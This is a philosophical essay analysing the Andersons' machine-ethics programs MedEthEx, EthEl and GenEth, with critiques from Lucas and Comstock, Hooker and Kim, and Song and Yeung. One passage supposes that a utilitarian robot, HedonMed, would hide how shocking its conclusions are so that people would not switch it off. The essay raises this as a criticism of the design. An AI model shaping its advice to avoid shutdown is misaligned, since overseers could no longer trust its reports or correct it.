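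In both undecided cases, harm is at stake but benefit isn't. Suppose a patient believes a false rumour and refuses a tetanus booster, which would protect him from a disease but wouldn't otherwise improve his life. None of the four verdicts settles what the doctor should do. The chemotherapy case doesn't settle it because some benefit was also at stake, and the earlier rumour case doesn't because no harm was.

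The clause the program learned for chemotherapy determined its answers in these cases. That clause had to exclude the reversed rumour case, whose differentials are 0, +2 and −2. The chemotherapy differentials are +2, +2 and −2, so only a minimum for harm could separate the two. That minimum and one for autonomy together excluded all four negative examples. Anderson and colleagues say their program is biased towards constraining as few duties as possible, so it set no minimum for benefit. A clause that also required a benefit differential of at least 1 would have fitted the training cases equally well but would not have covered the booster.

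Dominance limits the possible verdicts in the two undecided cases. The doctor could try again to persuade the patient in both, accept the refusal in both, or accept it when the harm is slight and try again when it is severe. She could not consistently try again when the harm is slight but accept the refusal when it is severe.

Four cases were enough mostly because the grid is small and dominance is a powerful assumption on a grid that size. The choice of cases also helped. The infection case is the hardest one in which to accept a fully autonomous refusal, so it settles all the easier ones. If the ethicists had instead judged a fully autonomous refusal with nothing at stake, dominance would have settled only one of the other eight cases with full autonomy, the one with a slight benefit and no harm at stake, which follows from the rumour case. But a learner with the same preference for few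 conditions could still have produced the clause "autonomy at least 3" and the same verdicts, so a reader couldn't tell from the finished rule whether an ethicist had ever considered a patient who would die.

### Does the rule support Ross on harm and benefit?

Under the learned rule, when a patient's autonomy is partial, any harm is a reason to try again to change the patient's mind, but a benefit is a reason only if it is large. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the rule "supports Ross's insight" that violations of non-maleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence.

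The four training verdicts don't support this. They also fit a different rule, which treats harm and benefit exactly alike. Under that rule, the doctor should try again if autonomy is partial and the harm and benefit at stake add up to at least 2. She should therefore accept the refusal in the infection case, because autonomy is full, and in the rumour case, because the total is only 1. She should try again in the chemotherapy and facial growth cases, where the total is 2.

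The two rules give different answers in only one of the 18 cases, where autonomy is partial, the harm is slight and there is no benefit. The answer is to try again under the learned rule and to accept the refusal under the symmetrical one. The learner's bias toward short clauses decided this case and one other, so the learned rule treats harm and benefit differently because of that bias.

Only verdicts on cases outside the training set could support Ross. An ethicist might well judge that the doctor should try again in that case. Comparing her verdict with the one in the rumour case would give some evidence that a slight harm matters more than a slight benefit. Anderson and colleagues may have had such a verdict, since they describe testing a principle on further cases as part of their method, but their article describes only the four training cases. If they did have one, the evidence for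 Ross comes from the ethicist's two verdicts, not from what the program did with the four training cases.

The dilemma is also a poor test of Ross's view. He had in mind injuring one person to help another. In MedEthEx, harm and benefit never conflict, because preventing harm and doing good both count in favour of trying again. Much of the harm in these cases comes from an illness that the doctor has failed to treat, whereas Ross was describing a duty not to injure people.

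### Why constant weights fail, and how the scale matters

An earlier program by the same team, called Jeremy, followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure after subtracting displeasure. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person and how likely this was. Jeremy converted the amount into a number from −2 to +2 and the likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplied the two, and added the results for everyone affected.

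MedEthEx might have worked similarly, multiplying each duty differential by a constant weight and preferring the action with a positive total. Anderson and colleagues reject this because they think linear weights can't capture the relations between duties. Their article doesn't prove this but cites a paper they wrote in 2005. For MedEthEx, though, the four training cases are enough to prove it.

Let H, B and A be the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy. Each verdict requires the weighted total for the right action to be greater than zero:

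- Infection: 3A > 4H + 4B
- Rumour: 2A > 2B, so A > B
- Chemotherapy: 2H + 2B > 2A, so H + B > A
- Facial growth: 4B > 2A, so 2B > A

The rumour and facial growth cases together require 2B > A > B, so A and B must both be positive. Multiplying the chemotherapy condition by four gives 4H + 4B > 4A, but the infection case requires 3A > 4H + 4B. Together these imply 3A > 4A, which is impossible when A is positive, so no constant weights fit the four verdicts.

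The proof depends on how the designers scored autonomy. From the chemotherapy case to the infection case, the differentials for harm and benefit double from 2 to 4, while the autonomy differential rises only from 2 to 3. Autonomy loses in the chemotherapy case but wins in the infection case. Weights can't produce both results as long as a fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than a partly autonomous one.

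The dilemma doesn't require that spacing. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, its autonomy differential would be 7. Weights of 1.05 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would then reproduce all 18 verdicts. With full autonomy, harm and benefit together could count for at most 4 × 1.05 + 4 × 0.6 = 6.6, which is less than 7, so the doctor would always accept the refusal. With partial autonomy, the autonomy differential is 2. A slight benefit counts for 1.2, so she would accept, but a large benefit counts for 2.4 and a slight harm for 2.1, so either would be enough for her to try again.

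A score of +4 would already fit the four training cases. Harm and benefit could then have the same weight, 0.55 each, with autonomy at 1. This is further evidence that the training cases don't show that harm weighs more than benefit.

So Anderson and colleagues are right about the scale they chose, but they haven't shown that the moral relations between the duties are too complicated for weights. The clauses do have one advantage over weights. They depend only on a fully autonomous refusal scoring higher than a partly autonomous one, whereas a weighted sum also depends on how much higher. An ethicist can rank the two refusals more easily than measure the difference between them.

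A more recent system learns weights from judged cases but lets them vary with the situation. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), start from the view that the reasons for and against an action have weights, and that an action is required when the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it. Other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason without being reasons themselves. The system estimates the weights with a genetic algorithm, which scores many candidate solutions by how well they meet a goal and builds new candidates from the best ones. In a model of this kind, the patient's refusal would be a reason to accept his decision, and his full understanding and freedom from constraints would strengthen that reason, which would have the same effect as raising the score from +2 to +6.

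### A learner that follows only precedent

MedEthEx gives a verdict on every case its judges leave open. It could instead have stopped at 16 verdicts and asked someone about the other two cases. Ilaria Canavotto and the philosopher John Horty develop this more cautious kind of approach in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). They model how norms are learned on the common law, where a court must respect earlier decisions but may decide either way if those decisions don't settle the case before it. Its decision then constrains later courts. This lets many people build a body of norms one case at a time, without anyone ranking the considerations in advance.

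The approach builds on Horty's theory of legal precedent, in which each precedent includes the facts, the outcome and the reason for the decision. A decision implies that its reason outweighs the considerations on the losing side, and later decisions must not imply the opposite.

Recording the ethicist's reason in the chemotherapy case would affect what the decision implies for the booster case. If the doctor should try again because the patient will suffer harm, then preventing a slight harm outweighs respecting a partly autonomous refusal, and the doctor must also try again with the patient who refuses a booster. But if she should try again because of the harm and the lost benefit together, the decision implies nothing about harm alone and doesn't settle the booster case.

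Anderson and colleagues explain their verdict by citing both the harm of dying sooner and the lost chance of a longer life. When their program dropped benefit from the clause, it in effect replaced the ethicist's reason with a simpler one. An ethicist might accept the simpler reason, but MedEthEx has no step for asking her.

Following only precedent also has drawbacks. A doctor using an adviser can decide an open case herself, but a robot acting alone may have nobody to consult. The order in which cases arise also matters. If the first doctor to face an open case accepts the refusal, a later doctor who would have tried again has to follow her or show that her own case is different. Courts can correct bad precedents on appeal, and a network of advisory programs would need something similar. Someone also still has to specify the relevant considerations, since a precedent can't constrain later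 decisions until its facts have been described and each one assigned to the side it favours.

Work on this idea has continued. Alcaraz and colleagues cite Canavotto and Horty's paper for the complaint that it is unclear what norms a bottom-up system has learned and how anyone could make sense of its decisions. Horty also co-leads a project called AXAIS with the logician Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Mateis. According to WWTF, a Viennese research fund, the project aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain. It also aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions, much as lawyers reason from cases. The project therefore combines written rules with precedents, whereas MedEthEx has only the verdicts and a list of duties.

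### Conflicting duties and vague terms

Critics of top-down design object that rules can conflict and that somebody has to choose which one takes priority. MedEthEx handles such conflicts well in the dilemma it was built for. Its learned rule picks exactly one action in each of the 18 cases without strictly ranking the duties. When autonomy is partial, for example, a large benefit justifies another attempt at persuasion but a small one doesn't. A programmer who always ranked autonomy above beneficence, or the reverse, would get one of these cases wrong. Somebody still chose the priorities in MedEthEx, but did so by judging cases.

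Anderson and colleagues hoped to find out whether the rule would extend to other dilemmas involving the same three duties, but it doesn't. Suppose a patient has no preference between two treatments. One prevents a severe harm but gives up a large improvement in his quality of life, and the other does the reverse. The differentials for the first treatment are +4 on harm, −4 on benefit and 0 on autonomy. The first treatment is preferable under the rule's clause about harm, but the second is preferable under its clause about benefit. So the rule contradicts itself in the kind of direct conflict between harm and benefit that would best test the claim about Ross.

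The method can repair this fault. An ethicist could judge the new case, and the program would tighten one of the clauses to exclude the wrong answer. Anderson and colleagues chose explicit logical clauses partly because a program can automatically check whether they are consistent across all cases, and extending that check to new dilemmas would reveal the contradiction. But they required a satisfactory ethical theory to be consistent, and the learned rule is consistent only within the dilemma it came from. In other dilemmas, the objection that rules conflict applies again, and people have to make further judgements to answer it.

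MedEthEx does less well against the objection that moral terms are vague. The learned rule is precise, but the choice of numbers to enter into it is vague. Rating autonomy as partial rather than full changes the verdict for seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit. In the infection case, a doctor who regards the patient's religious beliefs as an irrational fear would rate his autonomy as partial. Under the rule, she should then try again, although the patient and his reasons are the same.

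The chemotherapy case is even harder to score. Anderson and colleagues count dying sooner as a harm and losing the chance of a somewhat longer life as a lost benefit, but these seem to be the same few months described in two ways. If the ethicist had counted them only as a harm, the case would have involved slight harm, no benefit and partial autonomy, and the training verdicts would have directly supported the claim that harm matters more than benefit. If she had counted them only as a slight benefit, the case would have had the same numbers as the rumour case but the opposite verdict, and no rule could have fitted both. The learned rule therefore depends on a decision about how to describe the case, made before learning began.

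Probability causes a similar difficulty. Jeremy took the size of an effect and its likelihood as separate inputs. MedEthEx's levels describe what an action will "likely" cause, so one number has to cover both. The definitions give no rule for scoring a one-in-ten chance of death. One doctor might call this a severe harm, while another might say that no harm is likely. If autonomy was partial and no benefit was at stake, MedEthEx would advise the first doctor to try again and the second to accept the refusal.

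The interface may reduce these disagreements because every user answers the same questions, but it can't remove them. Answering a question such as "Is the patient's fear irrational?" is as hard as applying the original term. Critics of top-down systems raise the same problem, and learning the rule from cases doesn't help solve it.

### The five questions asked of MedEthEx

Beauchamp and Childress chose the considerations. Anderson and colleagues narrowed them to the three they thought the dilemma involved, and counted only harm to the patient. If the man in the infection case could pass his infection to his family, his numbers would be the same, so MedEthEx would still advise the doctor to accept his refusal. MedEthEx learned that verdict from a case in which only he was at risk, so it would be a poor guide here.

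The designers defined satisfying a duty as a positive score and allowed only minimum values in the clauses, so scoring higher on a duty can never count against an action. Any rule of this form respects dominance, so the program could not learn that an extra benefit sometimes makes an action worse.

The designers also set the scale. They gave harm and benefit five levels each and autonomy only three, and they scored a fully autonomous refusal one point higher than a partly autonomous one. The ethicist then placed each training case on the scale, and a doctor using the program does the same for her patient.

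Buchanan, Brock and the team's ethicist supplied the four verdicts. Anderson and colleagues assumed that other ethicists would agree, but give no figures for how many would. The rule's content comes from the moral judgement in these verdicts that respect for a fully autonomous decision outweighs even a probable death, while respect for a partly autonomous one does not outweigh a large benefit.

Dominance settles 12 of the 14 cases that were not in the training set, and the learner's preference for short clauses settles the other two. An ethicist checking all 18 verdicts could confirm or correct those two in a few minutes, and then no verdict would depend on that preference. With more duties, finer scales or more than two possible actions, there would soon be too many cases for anyone to check.

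## The medication reminder and the choice of a moral theory

EthEl is the Andersons' design for an ethical elder-care robot, and its first task was to remind a patient to take medicine. MedEthEx advised a doctor, who could disregard the advice. EthEl acts without a doctor present, so it must work out when to remind the patient and when to report a refusal to an overseer, usually a physician. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes a version on Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could walk to the patient with the medicine, talk to him and email the overseer. The Andersons knew of no earlier robot that had relied on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

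The dilemma is small, but two groups of critics have used it to argue that the Andersons chose the wrong moral theory before any learning began.

### When to remind and when to notify

The overseer tells the robot when the patient should take the medicine, how much harm missing it could do and how soon, and how much good the medicine could do and how soon that good would be lost. The robot uses this to calculate levels for its duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy, and updates them as time passes. It reminds the patient once its rule ranks reminding above not reminding. It notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

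*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (Lucas and Comstock, 2015) gives the example of Edith, who is an hour late with her medicine. Waiting a little longer will do no harm. A reminder scores (0, 0, −1) for harm, benefit and autonomy, and not reminding her scores (0, 0, +2), so the robot leaves her alone. As the delay becomes dangerous, the scores for a reminder rise to (1, 1, −1) and then (2, 2, −1), and the robot reminds her.

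In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson imagine what a more capable robot might do when a resident refuses medication. The resident is deep in conversation and puts off a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts this. Later, a doctor indicates that the resident will soon be in much pain without it, so the robot reminds him again. When he ignores the second reminder, the robot tells a nurse.

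The robot learns nothing while it does this. The learning took place when the designers wrote the software, and the rule seems to have come from MedEthEx. Lucas and Comstock's account of EthEl's training has the same 18 cases and four agreed verdicts. MedEthEx also used the same autonomy levels, −1 for challenging a fully autonomous refusal and +2 for accepting one.

The rule doesn't transfer easily. One of MedEthEx's clauses makes an action preferable whenever its autonomy differential is at least 3, however much harm is at stake. Not reminding Edith has a differential of exactly 3, so a robot that applied this clause to these levels would never remind her. Lucas and Comstock don't run into this difficulty because they add up each action's levels and compare the totals, which the learned rule doesn't do.

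Under the 2010 article's rule, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote his welfare. MedEthEx's rule also required that the decision not be fully autonomous. Without that condition, the rule leads to the opposite advice about the man who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. Dropping the condition is a large moral change, though it is easier to defend for a robot that only reports to a doctor, since the doctor can still accept the refusal.

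A change of scale would be enough to produce it. GenEth later learned a rule for notifying, using an autonomy scale that ran only from −1 to +1. Notifying is preferable under this rule if any of these is true:

- the harm differential is at least 1
- the benefit differential is at least 3
- the harm differential is at least −1, the benefit differential at least −3 and the autonomy differential at least −1

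On GenEth's scales, MedEthEx's rule gives the same answers. The autonomy differential can't exceed 2, so the clause that protected fully autonomous refusals never applies. The table shows what MedEthEx's rule recommends when only the autonomy scale changes.

| What is at stake | Autonomy scored −2 or +2 | Autonomy scored −1 or +1 |
|---|---|---|
| A little comfort | don't notify | don't notify |
| A large benefit | don't notify | notify |
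| Any harm | don't notify | notify |

Learning also has little effect on when the robot notifies the overseer. Anderson and Anderson say that notifying the overseer too soon could violate the patient's autonomy. On the narrower scale, the robot notifies as soon as the harm level rises above 0. When that happens depends on the overseer's estimates and the designers' formula for turning hours into levels. An overseer who expects harm sooner will get an earlier email under the same learned rule.

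### Could the cases have refuted the theory?

In Hooker and Kim's comfort medicine example, notifying scores (0, 1, −2) and not notifying scores (0, −1, 2). The Andersons' verdict is not to notify.

If the designers had started with a single duty, to do good, notifying would score 1 and not notifying −1. Not notifying, the action judged right, would then have a benefit differential of −2. The learner's clauses can only set minimum values, so any clause that allows −2 also allows +2, the differential for the same two actions in reverse order. No rule would therefore fit the verdict, and the designers would see that they had left something out.

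The cases can't show in the same way that a list of duties is too long. If the designers had added a duty of gratitude, the learner could still have fitted the verdict by setting no minimum for that duty.

The cases also cannot show that the theory behind the list is correct. A utilitarian could keep the single duty and change the scores. If being reported upsets the patient more than the medicine would comfort him, notifying scores −1 and not notifying scores 1. The single duty then fits the verdict, and nothing in the data favours three duties over one.

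So the critics are right that the Andersons chose the theory and the program did not learn it, but the Andersons never claimed otherwise. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they say that their team's ethicist became interested in machine ethics largely because of the "decision principle problem", the lack of a principle for resolving conflicts between duties. The program was meant to supply that principle.

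The Andersons give a separate defense of the theory. They argue that theories with one absolute duty have exceptions, and that prima facie duties can combine concern for consequences with other obligations and adapt to different domains. In an interview with the pair, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson accepts that utilitarians might regard net good as the only relevant feature. He thinks a finer breakdown may still be needed to make the reasoning behind a decision clear, which is a reason to program several duties even if utilitarianism is true.

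### A utilitarian reminder

For the Andersons, one advantage of prima facie duties is that they allow for "needed exceptions". Lucas and Comstock reply that this begs the question. We make exceptions in everyday judgements, but a moral theory should determine whether those exceptions are justified rather than assume that they are.

Lucas and Comstock argue that machines should follow satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism. Under this theory, happiness is the only good, and an act is right if its consequences are good enough, even if another act would have better ones. Their premises are that human beings have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that artificial agents have the same duties as human beings.

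Most of the dispute is about the first premise, which they largely assume. They openly take rightness to depend on consequences and happiness to be the only good thing. They observe that rival theories rest on assumptions they find questionable, such as a divine lawgiver or a fixed human nature, but they don't fully defend their own view.

They also leave unclear what counts as good enough. They define an adequate choice as one that makes some people happier without causing anyone unhappiness. Yet they would have a doctor leave Paul in slight pain so that Peter can have the medicine he needs to survive. A manuscript of the paper ends with machines that have "only the duty to produce the greatest good", which is a duty to maximize rather than satisfice.

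Their imagined robot, HedonMed, would start from the same expert judgements as EthEl and at first give similar answers. It would respect Edith's autonomy because feeling in control is part of a happy life. When it lacked time or information, it would fall back on rules of thumb, as the philosopher R. M. Hare recommended for people. With more information, it might override those rules so often that they no longer counted as duties.

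The two theories can conflict over the reminder if the patient will never find out that the robot notified the overseer. He then loses no feeling of control, and he gains some comfort if the overseer persuades him to take the medicine, so HedonMed would presumably notify the overseer. On the Andersons' view, doing so without the patient's knowledge could still violate his autonomy.

The charge of begging the question is less damaging because Lucas and Comstock rely on intuitions too. They agree that a moral theory should begin with considered judgements, and they recommend their own theory partly because it gives intuitively correct verdicts in well-established cases, including the reminder. If agreement with intuition supports utilitarianism, it can also support prima facie duties.

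They fairly point out that the Andersons' method has no way to conclude that the ethicists' agreed verdicts were wrong, whereas HedonMed could eventually overrule the judgements it started from. But HedonMed would hold back any decision so shocking that people would switch it off. Its users could not then tell whether its advice reflected its calculations or only what it predicted they would tolerate.

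### Rules from the consistency of reasons

Hooker and Kim want to avoid relying on intuition. They start from the idea that an action, unlike mere behaviour, rests on reasons that the agent takes to justify it. An action therefore has the form of a conditional, "if these reasons apply, do this", which they call an action plan. Since reasons justify the same thing for everyone, an agent who acts on a plan must accept it for anyone the reasons apply to.

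Someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons did the same, the shop would lock the watches up and he could no longer get away with it. His plan therefore fails what Hooker and Kim call the generalization principle. In symbols, agent a's plan C(a) ⇒ A(a) passes only if

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

Here C stands for the reasons and A for the action. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". The thief would have to believe that everyone could follow his plan while his own reasons still applied.

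A second principle forbids plans that interfere with other people's plans. Suppose you plan to cross the street to catch a bus, provided no cars are coming. I violate your autonomy if I pull you back when the road is clear, but not if I pull you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed, because your plan never included crossing in front of one. A third principle requires the agent to choose, from the plans that pass the first two tests, one it can rationally believe produces the most utility.

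Applying these principles to the reminder reverses the Andersons' verdict. The patient may prefer that nobody tell the overseer, but Hooker and Kim say that a preference is not an action plan. Notifying the overseer doesn't stop the patient from doing anything he plans to do, so it doesn't violate his autonomy. They also assume that notifying produces more utility, so the third principle favours it. They looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for a justification of the opposite view and found only the authors' expert opinion.

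They then change the case so that the patient loses some privileges if the robot reports him. Suppose these are trips into town. If he agreed to this arrangement when he moved in, he can't rationally plan to refuse his medicine and still go on the trips, so notifying doesn't interfere with any rational plan of his. If he never agreed, he may well have a rational plan that the report would block, so the robot should not notify. They arrive at the rule that the robot should notify when a patient misses his medicine and has given informed consent to notification.

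In the Andersons' terms, Hooker and Kim would change the autonomy score for both actions in the original case to 0. Notifying would then be better in one respect and worse in none. The two pairs disagree about how to score the case, so their disagreement arises before learning begins.

Hooker and Kim's method still depends on judgement about how to describe a plan. A patient might plan to skip the medicine and keep this from the staff, and notifying them would certainly interfere with that plan. Hooker and Kim also require a plan to state the agent's reasons as generally as possible. Otherwise an ambulance driver who is late to meet his boss could justify using the siren by describing circumstances so unusual that it would hardly matter if everyone in them did the same. They acknowledge that people must identify the plans and that they do not analyse "interference" further. Their account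 does have one clear advantage, because it supports the verdict with a reason that people can dispute.

### Facts, values and the judgement of ethicists

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) turns the same approach into a hybrid in which learning supplies only facts. Ethical theory produces a test proposition for each action plan, and observation shows whether the proposition is true. For example, an ambulance driver may use the siren on every trip only if sirens would still clear the road if every ambulance did this. A survey could show that other drivers would start to ignore the sirens. In the medication reminder case, observation might establish whether patients understood what they had consented to, but not that consent matters.

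Kim and colleagues separate the two roles because no statement about what people do or believe can establish by itself what they ought to do. This is a good objection to a machine that copies behaviour, but it applies less clearly to the Andersons' systems. "It is right not to notify here" is already a moral statement, so drawing a rule from it does not derive an ought from an is. It would do so only if the training data recorded only what ethicists believe. The designers have to accept the ethicists' verdicts as correct, so it matters how reliable the ethicists are.

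Hooker and Kim's evidence was about how ethicists behave, but an ethicist can correctly judge that she should give more to charity and still not do it. The 2021 paper has better support. It cites five studies from 2012 to 2020, including two by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, for the claim that ethicists' intuitions and judgements about cases are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as lay people's.

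That undermines any general claim that ethicists judge better than other people. It doesn't show that they are wrong about the reminder, since a factor that tips a close dilemma may make no difference to an easy one. The Andersons train only on cases where ethicists agree, which should remove many of the close ones but doesn't protect against a bias that all the ethicists share.

In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson still maintains that applied ethicists who know the domain have an expertise that others lack. Knowing the domain could well help them notice what matters in a case, for example that a patient's medicine affects his judgement. But they could be good at noticing what matters and still be swayed by irrelevant influences.

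Kim and colleagues propose instead to evaluate training data by principles that ethical theory justifies independently. But they expressly decline to defend the principles they use, and philosophers disagree about such principles too. If bias affects philosophers' judgements about cases, it may also affect their judgements about which principles are sound.

### The manager and the ten thousand shareholders

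In Hooker and Kim's example, a company gives false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. They use the example to argue that the score for violating her autonomy must grow with the number of shareholders who gain.

This follows only if the system adds up levels. One clause of MedEthEx's rule depends only on autonomy. If testifying scores −2 on autonomy and refusing scores +2, refusing has a differential of 4 and is preferable no matter how many shareholders would gain. The value of the manager's autonomy therefore doesn't have to change with the number of shareholders.

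However, the protection depends on the scale. If autonomy runs from −1 to +1, as in GenEth's rule for notifying, that clause can never apply, and a large enough benefit would favour testifying. If prison also counts as a harm to the manager, the clause about harm favours refusing, and the rule contradicts itself. Neither rule came from cases like this, so a designer would need new verdicts to use either one safely for the manager.

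Someone also has to decide how to score the benefit to ten thousand people. If the designers include the number of people in the duty level, many tiny gains might score +2, the same as a great improvement in one patient's life. The benefit to a million people could score no higher. This limit helps the manager, but it could cause problems in other cases. Suppose a patient doesn't want the robot to report his infectious disease, and reporting it scores −2 on autonomy. The clause that protects the manager would then forbid the report whether one neighbour or a whole town was at risk.

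So the objection is wrong about the arithmetic, but it shows that somebody must decide how the number of people affects the levels, and that decision can't come from the learned rule.

### Several theories in one machine

In *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, Song and Yeung respond to disagreement between moral theories by proposing a machine with explicit rules from several of them, such as maximizing utilitarianism, satisficing utilitarianism and contractualism. A "principle of selection" activates a rule if and only if the information it needs is all available or easy to obtain and calculate. Machine learning only estimates the quantities in the rules. As in Kim and colleagues' hybrid, it is supposed to supply facts without changing the moral principles.

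To apply a maximizing rule to the reminder, the robot would need to know how likely the patient is to take the medicine after a report, how much the medicine would help him and how much the report would upset him. To apply a rule against reporting him without consent, it would need to know only whether he had consented. If the robot has all this information, both rules are active and may conflict. Song and Yeung admit that such conflicts can occur, but expect them to be uncommon because the information for maximizing is rarely available and because less extreme theories often agree.

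Their claim to handle moral disagreement better than a top-down system is therefore weak. The designers no longer have to pick one theory, but they still have to pick the list of theories and the principle for choosing among them, and people can disagree about those too. The availability of information is also an odd basis for choosing between theories. If the overseer gave the patient a better health monitor, the robot might switch from respecting his refusal to maximizing his welfare, even though his claim to be left alone would be the same.

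Song and Yeung consider a similar problem in war, where an autonomous weapon might activate the maximizing rule and sacrifice a few civilians to save many soldiers. They say this would be wrong, but also that all the theories in the machine are equally justified. If so, it is hard to see why the weapon's choice would be wrong. The Andersons' method at least lets an ethicist's verdict count against a rule.

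The claim about opacity is better. Engineers may be unable to get a usable explanation of why a neural network trained directly on moral verdicts chose an action. In Song and Yeung's design, an engineer could find out which principle was active and what numbers went into it, though not how the machine estimated those numbers. Song and Yeung accept this remaining opacity because they think the benefits outweigh the risk.

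However, their design would be more opaque than EthEl's. EthEl's rule is a few readable clauses, and its levels come from figures the overseer entered. Machine-learned estimates would help where nobody can supply such figures, but some would involve moral judgement. A program that estimates how much a report would "harm" a patient needs a standard of harm, and the training data may set that standard without anyone examining it.

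### Abstaining where ethicists disagree

The Andersons think that most ethicists would agree about many particular cases within a limited domain, and that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists don't agree. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) add that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

Hooker and Kim's reply that declining to choose is also a choice applies to the reminder, because the robot has no neutral option once it is at work. If it does nothing, it has chosen not to notify the overseer. If it refers the question to a human, it has notified the overseer, which is the act in dispute.

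The Andersons can avoid this by abstaining earlier, and they say it would be unwise to let such systems operate in a domain without consensus. Nobody then has to decide what the robot should do in disputed cases, but patients lose any help it would have given in undisputed ones.

It is still unclear how much agreement is enough. The Andersons treated the comfort medicine as a clear case, but Hooker and Kim reject their verdict. If this disagreement counts, the reminder itself may not have enough agreement to qualify. If it doesn't, someone must decide whose agreement matters, and that decision also comes before the learning.

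Susan Anderson has since relaxed the policy. She and Michael Anderson used to hold that machines should not make life-and-death decisions autonomously, because such decisions are controversial. In the 2021 interview, she makes an exception for driverless cars, which she expects to cause far fewer deaths than human drivers. She would consider letting a majority of the public decide what the cars should do in dangerous situations, if that would persuade people to accept them. She regards this as consistent with her earlier position because people would still choose the rules. But that is true of every system the Andersons have built, so it can't explain why some domains should be off limits.

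### The five questions asked of EthEl

The Andersons took the considerations from Beauchamp and Childress, as they had for MedEthEx, and again left out justice. That is reasonable for one patient and one medicine, but a robot on its rounds has to divide its time between residents. The full version of EthEl that the Andersons imagine also has a duty to maintain itself, so that it recharges when its batteries run low. Michael Anderson explains that this duty protects its ability to serve its user and doesn't give the robot moral standing.

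The designers decided the direction of each duty, but that doesn't settle which actions satisfy the duty. Hooker and Kim, for example, accept that respect for autonomy counts in an action's favour but deny that notifying fails to respect autonomy.

The designers and an ethicist working with them set the ranges of the scales, and the designers wrote the formula that changes the levels over time. The overseer estimates the greatest possible harm and benefit of each medicine, so the same robot could behave differently with the same patient depending on whether the physician is cautious or relaxed.

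EthEl's first rule appears to come from the four verdicts that trained MedEthEx. Those verdicts concern a doctor who can ask a patient why he is refusing and judge whether his decision is autonomous. The Nao robot started from the assumption that the patient was a competent adult.

Dominance and the learner's bias settle the cases nobody judged, as they did in MedEthEx. The robot faces such cases more often because the levels change through the day, and each change can produce a combination no ethicist has considered. When the rule ranks several actions as equally good, the robot may choose any of them. If two duties are still very closely matched when time runs out, Michael Anderson thinks it is enough to pick either.

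## How GenEth builds its list of duties with an ethicist

In MedEthEx and EthEl, the designers chose the duties and their scales before giving the programs any cases. Anderson and Anderson later acknowledged in *GENETH* that their earlier work assumed specific duties and ranges, which biased the learning algorithm towards them. GenEth, the program they built in response, starts with no duties. An ethicist enters judged cases one at a time, and the program builds its list of duties from them.

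Before GenEth, Anderson and Anderson (2011) had already proposed, in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, that a machine could learn the features of dilemmas and the duties themselves, as well as the decision principle, through a dialogue with ethicists. Of their systems, GenEth should be the most likely to avoid the objection that the moral theory was in place before learning began.

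### Features, duties, actions, cases and principles

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) builds its scheme from five terms. A feature is something about an action that matters ethically, such as harm or respect for autonomy. A whole number gives its degree, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. Each feature has one duty, either to maximize it or to minimize it. If the duty is to maximize the feature, the duty level equals the feature's number. If the duty is to minimize it, the duty level is that number with its sign reversed.

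An action is a list of duty levels, and a case is a judged pair of actions, which the program stores as duty differentials. A principle is a rule of this form:

p(a₁, a₂) is true if
(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Here p(a₁, a₂) means that the first action is ethically preferable to the second, Δd is the differential for a duty, and each v is a lower bound. Each set of brackets is one clause. MedEthEx's rule had the same form, but its designers fixed the number of duties, *n*, in advance. In GenEth, *n* can change with every case.

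### When should a car take over from its driver?

The 2014 paper's main example is a car that can take control when its driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The ethicist enters six cases and ends up with five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in the lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. The table gives the differentials for the preferable action.

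| Case | Right action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | leave alone | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | take over | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | leave alone | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 4. The driver brakes for a hay bale, and the vehicle close behind will hit the car | take over | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
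| 5. The driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. The driver is about to hit a person and hasn't braked | take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

For case 1, the ethicist names only the first three features. Taking over scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). Subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives differentials of (0, 0, 2). The program reverses the pair to make a negative example, (0, 0, −2). Since the levels range from −1 to +1, the differentials can range from −2 to +2.

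The program begins with a rule that sets every lower bound at −2. This rule covers every pair of actions in either order, including both the positive and the negative example. The program then raises the bounds until the rule no longer covers the negative example. Raising the bound for autonomy to −1 is enough, so the first rule it produces requires an autonomy differential of at least −1.

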